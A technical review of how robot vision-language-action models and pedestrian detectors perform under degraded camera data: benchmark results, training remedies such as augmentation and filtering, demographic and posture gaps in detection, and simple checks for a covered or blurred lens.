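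Much of the models' apparent tolerance to changed light comes from the wrist camera. When the light changed, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by 11.3 percentage points with a wrist camera and 27.1 without one. OpenVLA and Nora, which use only the scene camera, lost 72.1 and 56.9 points. Fei and colleagues also replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell almost to zero when every camera was black, but three models still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of attempts when only the scene camera was black, so the wrist view alone was often enough to finish the task.

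They conclude that lighting changes mainly affect the scene camera, while the close-up wrist view stays fairly stable. The blackout test supports only part of this, because it shows how much a robot can do with the wrist view but not how much the new lighting altered that view. Relying on the wrist camera also has a drawback. In Suh and colleagues' tests, a black or frozen image from the wrist camera did more harm than the same fault in the scene camera.

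A model may also tolerate poor images because it has learned where objects usually are. Several models lost little performance when Fei and colleagues added distracting objects, but much more when they moved the target. An arm that heads for the bowl's usual position can succeed in bad light as long as the bowl is there. The same controller would probably tolerate bad light less well in a kitchen where people put things down anywhere.

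### When two faults occur together

Fei and colleagues also measured whether two disturbances do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. Let s₀ be the success rate with neither disturbance, s₁ and s₂ the rates with one of them, and s₁₂ the rate with both. If each disturbance removed its own share of the successes regardless of the other, we would expect

s₁₂ = s₁ · s₂ / s₀

Their measure, the compositionality gap, uses the successful attempts from all four conditions. It is the share of those successes that happened under both disturbances, minus the product of the share that happened under the first and the share that happened under the second. This simplifies to

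Δ = (s₀ · s₁₂ − s₁ · s₂) / (s₀ + s₁ + s₂ + s₁₂)²

The gap Δ is therefore negative exactly when the pair does more harm than the simple rule predicts.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57.3 per cent of attempts with a moved camera, 71.5 per cent with image noise and 36.7 per cent with both. If s₀ is 97.1 per cent, the rule predicts 42.2 per cent for both together. The gap is only about −0.008, but it corresponds to a shortfall of 5.5 percentage points. The shortfall was larger with a moved camera and a new background, where the model succeeded in 37.7 per cent of attempts against a predicted 50.6 per cent. All 15 pairs did worse than the rule predicts, and Fei and colleagues found a statistically significant interaction in 12 of them. Outside the laboratory, faults often occur together, as when darkness brings both noise and longer exposures, so tests of one fault at a time probably underestimate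 the loss.

### Why tests disagree about the size of the loss

Guo and colleagues tested π0 with their 17 disturbances and found that motion blur had little effect, lowering success from 96.0 per cent on clean images to 93.7 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that π0.5, its successor, kept 67 per cent of its normal success under mild blur, 35.6 per cent under medium blur and 0.5 per cent under strong blur. The results probably differ largely because of the strength of the blur, so a claim that a model is "robust to blur" means little unless it states how strong the blur was.

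The choice of disturbances can reverse a ranking. Guo and colleagues found π0 more robust than π0-FAST by 5.1 percentage points, but on LIBERO-Plus π0-FAST scored higher, with 61.6 per cent against 53.6. Guo and colleagues shifted and rotated the image but did not move the camera, and π0 falls furthest behind π0-FAST when the camera moves. If the tests that change the camera and the arm's starting pose are excluded from the first LIBERO-Plus results, π0 leads with an average of 73.8 per cent against 70.0.

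Guo and colleagues found in their tests that errors in the robot's actions did more harm than errors in its observations. Action noise of 2.5 per cent of the permitted range cut π0's success rate to 52.4 per cent, and noise of 5 per cent made it fail completely. They attribute this to compounding errors. They compared the two kinds of error by expressing every disturbance as a percentage of its maximum value, but 5 per cent of a pixel's brightness and 5 per cent of an arm's movement aren't physically comparable. The comparison also doesn't show which fault a real robot will encounter more often.

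Chen and colleagues ran seven models 93,800 times under 22 disturbances. Occlusion did the most harm, and under it the models kept on average 32.7 per cent of their normal success. Faults in proprioception, the arm's sense of its own position, were also serious. When zeros replaced all the proprioceptive readings, three models kept 7 per cent or less of their normal success, while the other four did about as well as they had with milder gaps in the data. Zero is a valid joint angle, so a model can easily treat missing readings as a real pose.

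The reported overall losses may be too high. One model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68 per cent of its normal success rate at all three strengths of blur. Because this loss of about a third did not grow with the blur, it may come from something else in the test set-up. Changes in success rate between strengths are better evidence, because the set-up stays the same.

### Newer models on the same tests

Newer models lose less performance. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists π0.5 at 96.9 per cent on the unchanged tasks, 96.1 under changed light, 86.7 under image noise and 72.0 with a moved camera. The older π0 scored 15.8 per cent with a moved camera. *StellaVLA* (2026) gives the model a structured example of the task and reports an average of 85.1 per cent over the seven kinds of change, 10.1 points above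 a comparable model. The gain was largest for moved cameras, at 23.5 points.

A newer model may not do better on every kind of change. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2 per cent success on unchanged tasks but 86.8 under changed light and 60.9 with a moved camera, the last little better than OpenVLA-OFT. Scores are comparable only if the tests match. Under the official rules, as *DIVA* (2026) describes them, developers train only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations and then run each of 10,030 disturbed tasks once, but *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a 15 per cent sample of those tasks.

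w²VLA, a small model that Tsagkas and colleagues trained on all 40 tasks, had the most uneven results. It succeeded in 88.6 per cent of attempts on the unchanged tasks, 88.1 per cent under image noise and 9.8 per cent with a moved camera. The model receives a map that marks the target on a grid of 16 by 16 image patches, and learns which arm movement goes with each patch. When the camera moves, the map still marks the right object, but the patch corresponds to a different place on the table.

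The researchers got the high score under noise by taking the objects' positions from the simulator, which image noise cannot affect, and they call the resulting scores an upper bound. They did this because the vision-language model that is supposed to find the object in the image and produce the map failed on LIBERO's crude graphics. In 3,775 time steps of the LIBERO-Object tasks, the map's peak never fell on the target. The test shows that the rest of the controller copes with noisy images when given the target's location, but not that the robot could find the target in those images.

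### Training on varied and corrupted data

The most common remedy is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. Domain randomisation, a related method, randomly varies the training conditions, usually in a simulator, so that real conditions look like one more variation.

Fei and colleagues produced their extra data by replaying LIBERO's recorded arm movements in altered scenes. They changed the camera angle, light, background, image noise and instructions, and added distracting objects. A recorded movement still works when only the camera has moved, because the arm and the objects have not. They kept the more than 20,000 runs that succeeded and used them to continue training a version of OpenVLA-OFT.

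| Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Light | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Arm's starting pose (not in the new data) | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| All seven kinds | 67.9% | 79.5% |

The largest gain, 37.2 points, was for moved cameras, a change the new data included. The training and test sets used different settings (camera angles differed by 5 degrees, for example), so the test shows that the model could handle new amounts of familiar changes. The new data left out only one kind of change, the arm's starting pose, where success improved but stayed low.

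How a developer uses the extra images also matters. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares several ways of training for moved cameras. The original model succeeded in 91.1 per cent of attempts with the normal camera and 16.8 per cent with a moved one. Mixing in images from other cameras raised success with the moved camera to 74.7 per cent but cut success with the normal camera to 78.7 per cent. Training on pairs of images that showed the same situation from two cameras gave 93.6 per cent with the normal camera and 79.8 per cent with the moved one. Adding a term to the training objective that favours the same action for both views raised these figures to 94.2 and 87.2 per cent. The last two versions used the same images, so the added term accounts for the final gain.

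### RobustVLA's consistency training

Guo and colleagues designed RobustVLA around the idea that a corrupted image doesn't change the correct action, because the cup is still where it was. At each training step, the method does the following:

1. It takes a recorded observation o and the demonstrator's action a.
2. It chooses one type of corruption, ω, and makes a corrupted copy, ω(o). It also adds a small amount of pixel noise, calculated to cause the largest error.
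3. It trains the model to produce the action a from both o and ω(o).
4. It alters the recorded action slightly, in the direction that the model fits worst, and trains on that version too. This prepares the model for errors in its own movements.

With E as the model's error, δ as the change to the action and the two weights λ set to 1, the quantity to reduce is roughly

E(o, a) + λ₁ · E(ω(o), a) + λ₂ · E(o, a + δ)

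Choosing corruptions at random can waste training on easy ones. RobustVLA instead gives each corruption i a score and picks the highest:

scoreᵢ = rᵢ + c · √(log n / nᵢ)

Here rᵢ is how much the corruption raises the model's error, n is the number of training steps so far, nᵢ is how many times the method has chosen that corruption, and c is a constant. The first term makes the method more likely to choose harmful corruptions, and the second makes it more likely to choose those it has rarely chosen.

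Averaged over the 17 disturbances, π0 succeeded in 62.6 and RobustVLA in 76.6 per cent of attempts. Success with dead pixels rose from 20.8 to 93.8 per cent, but success with colour changes rose only from 61.7 to 69.5 per cent. Performance on clean images hardly changed. Without the scoring rule, RobustVLA averaged 69.3 per cent. A version of π0 trained only on randomly chosen corruptions, without the other steps, averaged 61.8 per cent, slightly worse than the original.

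The researchers also tested a real arm after training on only 25 demonstrations per task. When picking up a blue bowl, π0 succeeded in 37.5 per cent of disturbed attempts and RobustVLA in 92.5 per cent. With 100 demonstrations, π0 reached 65 per cent and RobustVLA 95 per cent, so more ordinary data helped π0 but did not close the gap. The lighting changes in these trials were physical, but the camera faults were the same digital corruptions used in simulation.

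Another approach is to clean up the images while the robot runs. BYOVLA, an earlier method, finds the parts of an image that most affect the controller and repaints those that are irrelevant to the task. It raised π0's average to only 64.0 per cent in the same tests. RobustVLA needed around 11 seconds of computation per attempt, and BYOVLA was about 50 times slower, so it would take about nine minutes.

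### StableVLA's filter

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the network instead of the data in *StableVLA*. They compared a VLA's internal signals for clean and corrupted images and found that much of the damage occurred at the projector, the small network that passes image information from the vision encoder to the language model. An ordinary projector passes on the effects of noise along with everything else.

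A channel is one position in the list of numbers that the vision encoder produces for each image patch. The filter first measures which channels vary together across the image. An object such as a bowl should affect many channels in the same patches, whereas noise should affect them without a common pattern. The filter then calculates a gate between 0 and 1 for every pair of channels:

A = sigmoid(τ · G)

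G contains the measured relations between channels, τ is a learned number, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The filter multiplies a processed version of the image information by these gates. The filter can also remove fine detail that the arm needs, so the network runs an ordinary projector in parallel and adds the two results.

Fu and colleagues say that noisy channels get a gate near zero because they are only weakly related to the other channels. But the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so under this formula an unrelated channel would still pass at half strength. Only a strongly negative input to the sigmoid would close the gate. The filter may well work, but their explanation does not follow from the equation alone.

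StableVLA's training included none of the corruptions used in the tests, apart from ordinary cropping and mild colour changes. The table gives success at the highest severity, averaged over 18 or 19 corruptions. VLA-Adapter is the same design with an ordinary projector.

| Suite | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 58.5% | 82.0% | 62.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | 29.3% | 70.2% | 76.4% |
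| LIBERO-Goal | 47.3% | 71.9% | 64.2% |
| LIBERO-Long | 26.2% | 45.3% | 47.7% |

On degraded images, StableVLA beat its baseline in every suite, and on clean images its success rate was almost the same. StableVLA has 0.5 billion parameters and π0.5 has about 3 billion, but each outperformed the other in two suites. The training setting that controls how often StableVLA must work without the ordinary projector varied by type of task. A robot that does many types of task would need a single setting that works for all of them.

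### Does augmentation teach more than the corruptions it contains?

Fu and colleagues argue that training on corrupted images often makes a network memorise particular noise patterns, and that nobody can simulate every pattern a robot might meet. Guo and colleagues' results support this argument. When they trained π0 on random corruptions, its success rate rose from 20.8 to 54.5 per cent with dead pixels, but fell from 61.7 to 54.0 per cent with colour changes and from 93.1 to 80.8 per cent with irrelevant objects in the scene.

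Some of the benefit of training carries over to conditions the training did not include. Fei and colleagues' extra data contained no new starting poses, yet it raised success with them by 8.6 points. When Guo and colleagues trained a version of RobustVLA only on altered actions, with no corrupted images, its success with dead pixels still doubled to 40.8 per cent. But the same version did worse than π0 on shifted images, at 63.2 per cent against 74.6. RobustVLA's training included no external pushes on the arm, and its success against them rose by only 3.7 points.

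The evidence so far suggests that augmentation works well for new amounts of a familiar corruption but carries over weakly and unpredictably to new kinds. A direct test would train on all but one kind of corruption, test on the one left out, and repeat this for every kind. StableVLA's results come close to such a test, but Fu and colleagues' main comparisons do not include a version of VLA-Adapter trained on corrupted images. They show that the filter helps, but not whether it helps more than augmentation. A developer could also use the filter and augmentation together.

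RobustVLA's central assumption is that the correct action stays the same when sensor data is degraded. This is true, but the controller can't always work out that action from the degraded data. If a patch of mud hides the bowl, training can only teach the controller to reach for the bowl's usual place.

### From digital filters to physical tests

Fu and colleagues also tested their model on an Astribot S1, a two-armed robot. They smeared oil on a camera lens or put a plastic cover over it, and also ran tests with digital noise and blur. When the robot had to pack a doll into a box with the lens covered, StableVLA succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts and VLA-Adapter in 20 per cent. Each model had only ten attempts, so this is a difference between five successes and two, which could easily be chance. Averages over all four tasks are more informative:

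| Condition | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lens | 57.5% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| Digital noise | 7.6% | 33.3% | 20.8% |
| Digital blur | 23.3% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| Oil on the lens | 35.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Plastic cover | 20.0% | 47.5% | 52.5% |

With the plastic cover, StableVLA succeeded in 19 of 40 attempts and VLA-Adapter in 8, which is much better evidence that the filter helps. But π0.5 completed the most tasks under both physical faults, even though it lost more than StableVLA compared with its own clean result. Someone choosing a robot would care more about the number of completed tasks than the size of the drop. StableVLA would have ranked first if the robots had been compared only on the digital noise test.

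Digitally added random noise changes from frame to frame, so a controller has a chance to correct its mistakes, but oil on a lens blurs the same part of the image until someone cleans it off. LIBERO-Plus applies a fog filter to tabletop scenes, where real fog would hardly show. In fog with an extinction coefficient of 0.04 per metre, an object 1 metre from the camera keeps 96 per cent of its contrast. Success under that filter is therefore more relevant to a misted lens than to a robot working outdoors. LIBERO-Plus also changes the lighting without adding the sensor noise and motion blur that come with real darkness.

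*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, the kind of network from which developers build VLAs, on answering questions about a scene or pointing to an object. It groups about 7,200 examples by the physical cause of the poor image. The causes are materials (such as glass and glossy metal), viewpoint, lighting and geometry (such as occlusion and clutter). Some of the images are real photographs and others are edited versions of clear ones.

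In one part of the test, Wu and colleagues compared accuracy on the same questions before and after they edited the images to make them harder to read. The Qwen3-VL models fell from 51.0 to 35.5 per cent, and the newer Qwen3.6 models from 64.3 to 40.1, so the newer models' lead shrank from 13.3 points to 4.6. InternVL3.5 fell only from 10.0 to 9.9 per cent, but this is not evidence of robustness, because its accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall.

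Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. Their program identifies the main problem in an image, applies a matching correction, such as brightening a dark scene or enlarging a small object, and gives the model both the original and the corrected image. This produced modest gains. The model needs the original because a correction can remove or distort details needed to answer the question.

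RoboStressBench covers more realistic faults than a blur filter produces, but it involves no robot movement. A wrong answer to a question about a cup does not show whether an arm would have missed the cup or corrected its aim from the next image. The trials with real arms include movement, but only on a few tasks in controlled settings, with faults the researchers chose and applied. These trials cannot show how often a robot's lens gets dirty over months of work in a kitchen or warehouse, or how many failures that causes.

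Simulation can also make a task harder than it is in reality. LIBERO's "cream cheese" is a plain blue box, and the vision-language model in w²VLA could not find it from its name, although the same method located real objects precisely on a cluttered table. A success rate on LIBERO-Plus may therefore underestimate how well a robot would perform with ordinary, recognisable objects. It may also overestimate performance where objects are never in the same place twice.

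## When degraded sensing makes errors one-sided

Degraded sensor data can make a robot's errors one-sided as well as more frequent. The errors can be mostly in one direction, as when a car's software misses people in fog far more often than it reports people who aren't there. They can also affect some people or objects more than others, as when the software misses children more often than adults. Either kind of bias can occur alone. For example, a detector that never raises a false alarm but misses 30 per cent of every group errs in only one direction, at the same rate for each group. A distance estimate may be too long as often as it is too short, yet have errors twice as large for children as for adults.

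### Errors that lean towards the usual

Some sensor faults cause errors mostly in one direction. False lidar points in fog make an obstacle appear nearer than any real one, and glare can make one appear on an empty floor. A learned model adds another bias, because when the image contains little information, its output moves towards whatever was most common in training.

Suppose one in a hundred of the image regions a detector examines contains a person, so the odds of a person are 1 to 99 before the detector uses the image. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the image is if a person is there than if nobody is. A clear image with a ratio of 90 raises the probability of a person to 48 per cent, while a hazy one with a ratio of 3 raises it only to 3 per cent. The 3 per cent figure is correct on average, since most such hazy regions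 are empty, but it is far too low for every region that does contain a person.

Estimates of distance shift in a similar way. Suppose pedestrians in the training data are 30 metres away on average, with a typical spread of 10 metres, and fog adds an error of typically 10 metres to each reading z. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is then

30 + 0.5 · (z − 30)

On average, a person 15 metres away appears to be 22.5 metres away, and a person 45 metres away appears to be 37.5 metres away. The error is therefore most dangerous for the people closest to the car. Subtracting a fixed correction can't remove it, because the error varies with distance. The simulated arms that reached for a bowl's usual place may have succeeded in bad light for a related reason.

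### How one threshold creates unequal risk

A detector typically gives each image region a score and reports a person when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold T is 1.5 and scores vary around their average μ in a bell curve with a spread of 1. The probability of a miss is

P(miss) = Φ(T − μ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A clearly visible pedestrian has an average score of 3, and the detector misses that person 6.7 per cent of the time. If another pedestrian has half the contrast and an average score of 1.5, the detector misses that person 50 per cent of the time. The rule is the same for both, but the second pedestrian's risk is about seven and a half times as high.

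Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. If empty regions have an average score of 0, the trade-off is as follows:

| Threshold | Clear pedestrian missed | Half-contrast pedestrian missed | False alarms in empty regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 50% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 6.7% | 50% |

Giving the second pedestrian the protection that the first had originally would mean a false alarm in half of all empty regions.

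A gap between groups can also narrow because the detector gets worse for everyone. If thick fog cut both average scores to a tenth of their original values, the detector would miss 88 per cent of clear pedestrians and 91 per cent of half-contrast ones at the original threshold. The gap would shrink from 43 percentage points to 3, although both groups would be in much more danger.

### Skin tone

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), an early and often-cited test, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern divided pedestrians in American street images into lighter- and darker-skinned groups, keeping only people who filled at least 10,000 pixels. They ran eight versions of two standard detectors on images with 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. They measured average precision, which rises when a detector finds more people and reports fewer false ones.

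The result depended on how closely the detector's box had to match the labelled one. When a 50 per cent overlap counted as a match, average precision was 92.0 per cent for lighter-skinned people and 91.4 per cent for darker-skinned people. When the boxes had to overlap by 75 per cent, the figures were 67.1 and 55.9 per cent. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. Removing partly hidden people from the test did not close the gap.

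At night the gap reversed, but the night images contained only 15 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a result based on 100 people could be off by up to 17 points, and that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites their study for a 2.8 per cent loss of precision for darker-skinned people in low light. Wilson and colleagues' tables show a gap of that size for day and night images combined, and a gap in the opposite direction at night.

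In a larger study, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on four collections of street images, with 20,115 labels for age and 3,513 for skin tone. They reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often on average. King's College London publicised the finding in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*. In the revised version of the paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the average gap is 0.44 points.

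Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced almost all of the original gap. Each missed darker-skinned people about 30 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, while the gap for the other six detectors averaged about 0.2 points. Both also missed exactly 38.78 per cent of darker-skinned people, which is odd for two different networks and may be a sign of an error in processing the results. In the revised version, both missed under 4 per cent of darker-skinned people in dry weather.

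In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tested the detector DETR on a large set of photographs with detailed skin-tone labels. DETR performed better on lighter-skinned people in the full set, but better on darker-skinned people by most measures when they excluded photographs that showed people of different skin tones together. They also darkened the photographs by multiplying every pixel by a constant, which lowers the brightness without adding the noise of a real night image.

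Researchers placed different pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA to control for surroundings. Skin tone and gender made little difference to detection, but the simulated people were almost fully clothed, and only one pedestrian model represented each skin tone. Overall, the evidence for a large skin-tone gap in pedestrian detection is weak, but the night images include too few darker-skinned people to rule out a moderate one.

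### Body size, darkness and weather

The evidence on children is much stronger. In the revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues found that detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The next table averages the day and night results of four pedestrian-specific detectors from the first version. The revision did not change these detectors' overall miss rates for children.

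| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 29.5% | 62.7% |
| Children | 49.3% | 80.3% |
| Men | 27.7% | 58.5% |
| Women | 27.6% | 62.7% |

These detectors missed adults at night more often than children by day, so light mattered more than age. The gap between adults and children narrowed slightly at night, from 19.8 to 17.6 points, because misses rose more among adults than among children. The night images contained only about 70 children. For women, a gap of about 4 points appeared only at night. The tests do not establish why, and differences in clothing or in the places photographed could contribute.

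Size probably explains much of why detectors miss children more often than adults. Children fill fewer pixels, and Li and colleagues found that the people the detectors missed tended to have smaller bounding boxes. The gap remained when they randomly removed up to 80 per cent of the adults from the test data, so it does not depend on the mix of ages in the test. A shortage of children in the training data could still be part of the cause.

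Rain raised the average miss rate of all eight detectors from 17.9 to 29.1 per cent for adults and from 39.2 to 50.6 per cent for children, so the gap hardly changed. Li and colleagues note that three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors no longer showed a statistically significant age gap in rain. This is more likely due to the small sample than to fairer detection, because the percentages imply that the rainy images contained only about 20 children.

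In Pathiraja and colleagues' simulated fog, the largest difference in detection between body sizes fell from 9.45 points in clear air to 3.24 at 75 per cent fog intensity, then rose to 4.95 at full intensity. This is another gap that narrowed because detection got worse overall as the fog thickened. Close to the car, the size difference in the detector's confidence disappeared. A child who is hard to detect at a distance may therefore be easy to detect when the car is close, but the car then has less room to stop.

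### Posture, clothing and mobility aids

A person's posture also affects detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart. For people seen from the side, it was 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind and 3.0 points higher than for people facing the car. The side view matters most for safety because someone crossing the road usually appears in profile. All of these gaps kept the same direction when the researchers tested only people who appeared larger in the images, so size does not explain them.

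Hidden body parts had a much larger effect. When an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, as often happens behind a parked car, the miss rate rose by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for an arm or shoulder joint and 4.7 for part of the head.

Reflective clothing that helps human drivers see pedestrians may make those pedestrians harder for a car's automatic braking system to detect. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) tested braking systems under different street lighting. The tests used three 2023 car models and a dummy in white clothes, black clothes, black clothes with reflective strips, or a highly reflective jacket (Autobody News, *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention*). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where Kidd and Spivey work, warns in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian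 crash prevention sensors* (2025) that some systems may fail to recognise people in reflective clothing. One possible reason is that bright strips saturate part of the image or break up the outline of the body.

The effect varies between cars. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* summarises tests by the motoring organisation AAA in which high-visibility clothing at night improved the performance of some systems but made others fail to detect the pedestrian at all. A road worker can't tell which kind of car is approaching.

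Wheelchair users are harder to study because few datasets label them, and without labels a developer can't calculate a group's miss rate separately. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists a wheelchair's low profile and its resemblance to small vehicles and fixed obstacles as causes of missed detections. *PMMA* (2026) provides a dataset with nine categories of pedestrians, including people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, and tests seven detectors on it.

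### Thin training data for darkness and bad weather

Datasets collected on ordinary drives contain little bad weather. Of the 5,917 test images with labelled pedestrians that Li and colleagues used, 1,517 showed night scenes, only 277 were clearly rainy, and almost none showed fog or snow. Developers train on larger parts of the same collections. Images that combine uncommon features are rarer still, so a dataset with thousands of adults in daylight may have almost no children in rain at night.

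Rare conditions also have little effect on training. Suppose 1 per cent of pedestrians in a dataset are in fog, and a detector misses 5 per cent of people in clear air and 40 per cent in fog. Its average miss rate is 5.35 per cent. A change that halved the miss rate in fog but raised the rate in clear air to 5.3 per cent would increase the average to about 5.45 per cent, so training to minimise the average would work against it.

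Labelling hides some of the problem because people usually draw the boxes on the same camera images that the detector receives. If fog hides a pedestrian completely, the annotator draws no box, so the region counts as background in training and failing to detect the person doesn't count as a miss in testing. Li and colleagues also left out people less than 50 pixels tall and those who were more than slightly hidden, because their age and gender were hard to label reliably. Counting the people the camera could not show would require a second sensor or a record of where people stood.

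### Bias in the decision after detection

Unequal treatment can also arise when the sensor data is good. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models written descriptions of 3,157 traffic scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, and changed only the description of the pedestrian. Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop in 92 per cent of scenes when the text gave no gender, 61 per cent when the pedestrian was a woman and 10 per cent when the pedestrian was paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped in 95 per cent of scenes for a paralysed pedestrian and in at least 99.6 per cent for every other disability category. GPT-4o almost always stopped, with differences of around half a percentage point.

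Yoldas and colleagues also tested models that take images. They asked each model to guess the pedestrian's characteristics and, separately, to decide whether the car should stop. The decisions varied with the guesses, which could be wrong. Bad light might make such guesses less reliable, but the study did not test this. The results apply to general-purpose models, mostly small ones, answering questions, not to a complete self-driving system. They do show that a car could detect all pedestrians equally well and still yield to some more often than others.

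### Target recognition by military systems

The more dangerous error for a car is usually to miss a person, while for a weapon it can be to identify a civilian as a target. Lowering the detection threshold therefore protects pedestrians from a car but could expose more civilians to attack. A model that relies on patterns that were common in its training data could also be dangerous in a weapon. If most people carrying long objects in that data were fighters, the model might classify a farmer with a tool as a fighter when the image is too poor to show the difference.

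Blanchard and Bruun, in a 2024 background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), group the sources of bias in military AI into those in society, in data processing and algorithm development, and in use. Such bias can cause people and objects to be misidentified in targeting decisions. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, argue that it can also affect compliance with three principles of humanitarian law. Distinction requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilians, proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, and precautions require the attacker to take steps to spare them. Bruun and Bo consider the effect on precautions especially important.

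### What sensors, data and thresholds can correct

A better sensor can reduce the overlap between the scores of people and background. In the threshold example, suppose a larger lens collects four times as much light and halves the spread of the scores to 0.5. With the threshold at 0.75, the detector would miss the half-contrast pedestrian 6.7 per cent of the time and almost never miss the clear one, while false alarms would stay at 6.7 per cent. Changing the threshold alone could not reduce misses this much without raising false alarms.

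A different type of sensor, such as radar in fog, can help when visible light is the problem. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) uses thermal cameras to detect people at traffic lights. These cameras work in the dark, but Yoldas and colleagues cite research in which detectors that combined colour and thermal images generalised poorly because their training data was unbalanced. In AAA's tests, complete systems avoided night-time collisions in 60 per cent of cases in 2025, up from none in 2019. The tests do not separate the effect of better sensors from that of better software.

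Li and colleagues suggest brightening images or raising their contrast to make detection fairer. This may help a detector trained mainly on bright images, but it can't recover a pedestrian lost in the noise.

More data or different training can correct errors caused by too little training. When Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight of darker-skinned people in part of the training objective, average precision at 75 per cent overlap rose from 53.5 to 58.3 per cent for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 per cent for lighter-skinned people. The gap between the groups narrowed by only about a point.

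Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained a general detector, YOLOv12-S, on street images of pedestrians. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, the gap between people with their legs together and apart fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points. Extra data can reduce one inequality while increasing another. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate and the smallest gaps of the eight detectors. Its developers had trained it on several varied datasets, but its different network design may also have contributed.

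Changing a detection threshold only trades one kind of error for another. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues lowered the threshold for YOLOv12-X from 0.75 to 0.25, its overall miss rate fell from 51.3 to 18.9 per cent, and the gap related to leg position fell from 15.7 to 12.1 points. Their fairness measure excludes false alarms, so it doesn't show how many the lower threshold added. A car could use a lower threshold at night or in rain, because it can measure those conditions. It can't readily use a separate threshold for children, because it would have to recognise a child before deciding whether anyone was there.

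## Detecting a degraded sensor

A program can check each sensor reading before the controller acts on it. The program may examine the reading alone, compare it with a prediction or another sensor's reading, or use a network trained to estimate its reliability. Such checks can raise an alarm before the robot moves, whereas a monitor of the controller's behaviour has to wait for an action. The miss rate of a check is the share of bad readings it passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good readings it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a check, because one that flags every reading has a miss rate of zero.

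### Brightness, sharpness and missing returns

The simplest camera checks need only a few sums per image. A very low average brightness suggests a covered lens, and a count of pixels at their maximum value measures how much of the image is lost to glare. To measure sharpness, a program averages the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. This average falls when fog, dirt or poor focus blurs the image.

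Both measures can fail in the dark. A brightened night picture can have the same average brightness as a daytime one, so the program should also read the exposure time and amplification. Noise also looks like detail because it makes neighbouring pixels differ. If each pixel has random noise of typically 5 brightness levels, neighbouring pixels differ by 5.6 levels on average, even when the camera faces a blank wall.

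*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a detector for surveillance cameras that uses both brightness and sharpness. The detector keeps a running average of recent clean images and reports a covered lens when sharpness falls below 45 per cent of that average and brightness shifts by a moderate amount. It leaves any image that raises an alarm out of the average, because otherwise a cover that stayed on would gradually shift the average until the alarm stopped.

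They tested the detector and several simpler checks on short video sequences with digitally added covers. The table gives counts out of 80 sequences.

| Check | Covers missed | False alarms, unchanged scene | False alarms, lighting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in average brightness | 80 | 3 | 3 |
| Loss of sharpness | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Difference from a stored clean image | 1 | 25 | 80 |
| Combined detector | 5 | 3 | 8 |

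The sharpness check alone identified covered lenses about as well as the combined detector did. The combined detector caught more abrupt scene changes, finding them in 39 of 80 sequences, compared with 25 for the sharpness check.

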